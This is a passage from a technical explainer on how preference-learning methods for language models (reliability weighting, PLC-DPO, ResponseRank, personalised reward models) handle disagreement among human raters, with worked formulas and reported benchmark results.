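Developers often work with votes that have already been collected, so they can no longer choose the raters. Several recent methods change how a language model learns from those votes. Each assumes a particular reason why raters disagree, and that assumption determines how the method treats a lone expert's vote.

Huang and colleagues assume that each pair has one true preference and that disagreement comes mainly from unreliable raters. (They add that the true preference is a statistical device, not a claim that one answer must be objectively correct.) After estimating reliability with Dawid and Skene's method, they train on the most probable winner and give less weight to pairs on which the reliable raters disagree:

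weight = ½ [tanh((1 − H) / λ) + 1]

H is the entropy of the weighted vote, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the vote splits evenly, and λ controls how sharply the weight changes. If all the raters are equally reliable and λ is 0.5, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.98 and a three-to-two vote gets 0.53, whereas ordinary training would give both the same weight.

With this formula, the weight never falls below 0.5, so a pair that splits the raters evenly still keeps about half its influence. If one expert votes against nine novices, the flawed answer still wins and the weight falls only to 0.89. Under the reliability estimates from the earlier example, the expert's dissent would lower the weight even less.

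*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) estimates whether each label is correct, reversed or really a tie, without using raters' identities. It modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on comparisons. The estimate depends on how far training has moved the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, relative to the model it started from. The method treats a large shift in the label's favour as evidence that the label is correct, a large shift against it as evidence that it is reversed, and a small shift as evidence of a tie. It then trains the model on a mix of three objectives, which are to favour the chosen answer, to favour the rejected one, and to favour neither strongly, each weighted by the evidence for it.

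Cho and colleagues tested the method on 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. On average, a reward model scored the method's answers above ordinary DPO's 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 55.5 percent for the next-best method. The researchers also reversed some training labels at random. On one benchmark, the method still beat DPO trained on the original labels 65.6 percent of the time with 10 percent of labels reversed, 71.3 percent with 20 percent reversed, and 61.9 percent with 30 percent reversed. More errors shouldn't help, so differences of a few points on this benchmark probably mean little.

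Randomly reversed labels are the easiest errors for such a method to find, because the rest of the data contradicts them. A blind spot that most raters share is harder to find. If 64 percent of labels favour insecure but friendly code, the model will learn to favour it, and the experts' votes for secure code will look like reversed labels. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence can mislead when the model in training and the starting model share systematic errors.

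The method's treatment of ties has some support from human data. On MultiPref, it gave the tie explanation an average weight of 0.081 for pairs on which raters were unanimous, 0.090 for pairs on which they diverged and 0.100 for pairs that most raters called a tie. The weights rise in the expected order, but the differences are small.

*ResponseRank* takes a divided vote as information about the pair instead of a fault in the labels. If raters nearly all choose the same answer, the preference is probably strong, and if they split, it is probably weak. The method ranks comparisons by how much raters agreed on them and trains the reward model to reproduce the ranking. For one pair with high agreement and one with low agreement, whose winners lead by g₁ and g₂, it maximises

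[e^g₁ / (e^g₁ + e^g₂ + 1)] × [e^g₂ / (e^g₂ + 1)]

This comes to 0.46 when the lead is 2 for the agreed pair and 0.5 for the contested one. If the leads are swapped, it falls to 0.14, even though the model still picks the right winner in both pairs. Training therefore pushes the model to predict smaller leads for contested pairs, which the reward models Zhang and colleagues examined did not do.

On MultiPref, using agreement in this way raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley–Terry training. It also matched the ordinary model's score with about 30 percent fewer comparisons. Other signs of a strong preference helped less. Raters' own statements about whether a preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, which could be chance, and the time they took to answer didn't help. MultiPref's raters also had to write justifications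 and answer extra questions, which may have obscured any link between speed and certainty.

The method assumes that people disagree because the two answers are nearly equally good. This fits random error on close calls, but not a pair on which two experts firmly choose one answer and two crowdworkers firmly choose the other. The method would treat that pair as a near tie, although every rater was sure.

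### Keeping the disagreement

All of these methods still produce one score per answer. Coyne's list of design decisions includes whether a developer should preserve raters' disagreement or average it out. Technical reports often explain such decisions only partly or not at all.

Averaging loses information even if raters differ only in skill. Suppose half the raters give answer A a 2-point lead over B and B a 2-point lead over C, while the other half guess. In the combined votes, A beats B 69 percent of the time, and B beats C equally often. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts that A will beat C 83 percent of the time, but it does so only 74 percent of the time. No single set of scores fits all three results. According to Freedman and colleagues, Shirali and colleagues proved in 2025 that a single Bradley–Terry model can't represent a mixture of different raters.

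One alternative is to learn a range of scores for each answer. In the example that opened this section, experts' votes put A 2.20 points behind B, while novices' votes put it 0.85 ahead. A developer who sees both figures, instead of the single +0.58, knows that the groups disagree and can choose how to handle it. A rule that picks the answer whose worst score is highest would choose B, since B trails by at most 0.85 points in either group, while A trails by as much as 2.20. Freedman and colleagues mention work by Siththaranjan and colleagues that models raters as a distribution but doesn't track individuals, so it can't be used to decide whom to ask next.

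Other methods learn what each person wants. Poddar and colleagues learn a hidden description of each user, and Pitis and colleagues give the reward model information about the context in which someone is judging (both cited by Freedman and colleagues). PrefMoE, which Hosseini and colleagues describe, learns several reward functions and blends them according to the behaviour it is scoring. These methods suit disagreements about standards, such as when one student wants a comment on every line and another finds comments distracting, because each can get what they prefer.

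A personalised model can treat a rater's error as a preference. It would learn that novices like friendly code with pasted-in names and give more of it to the people least able to notice what is wrong with it. Error-correcting methods carry the opposite risk, because they can treat an expert's knowledge or a minority's taste as an error.

Freedman and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that all teachers want the same thing and differ only in how well they judge it. They point out that how to combine the preferences of people who want different things is an unsolved question in social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions. No algorithm can determine from the votes alone whether raters differ in what they noticed or in what they wanted, so the developer has to find out before choosing a method.

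Coyne recommends splitting the overall preference into separate questions, which lets a developer use a different method for each. For security, the developer can weight raters by their results on examples with known answers. For clarity, the developer can keep separate scores for beginners and professionals. A novice who can't detect security flaws would then have almost no influence on the security score but full influence on the beginners' clarity score.
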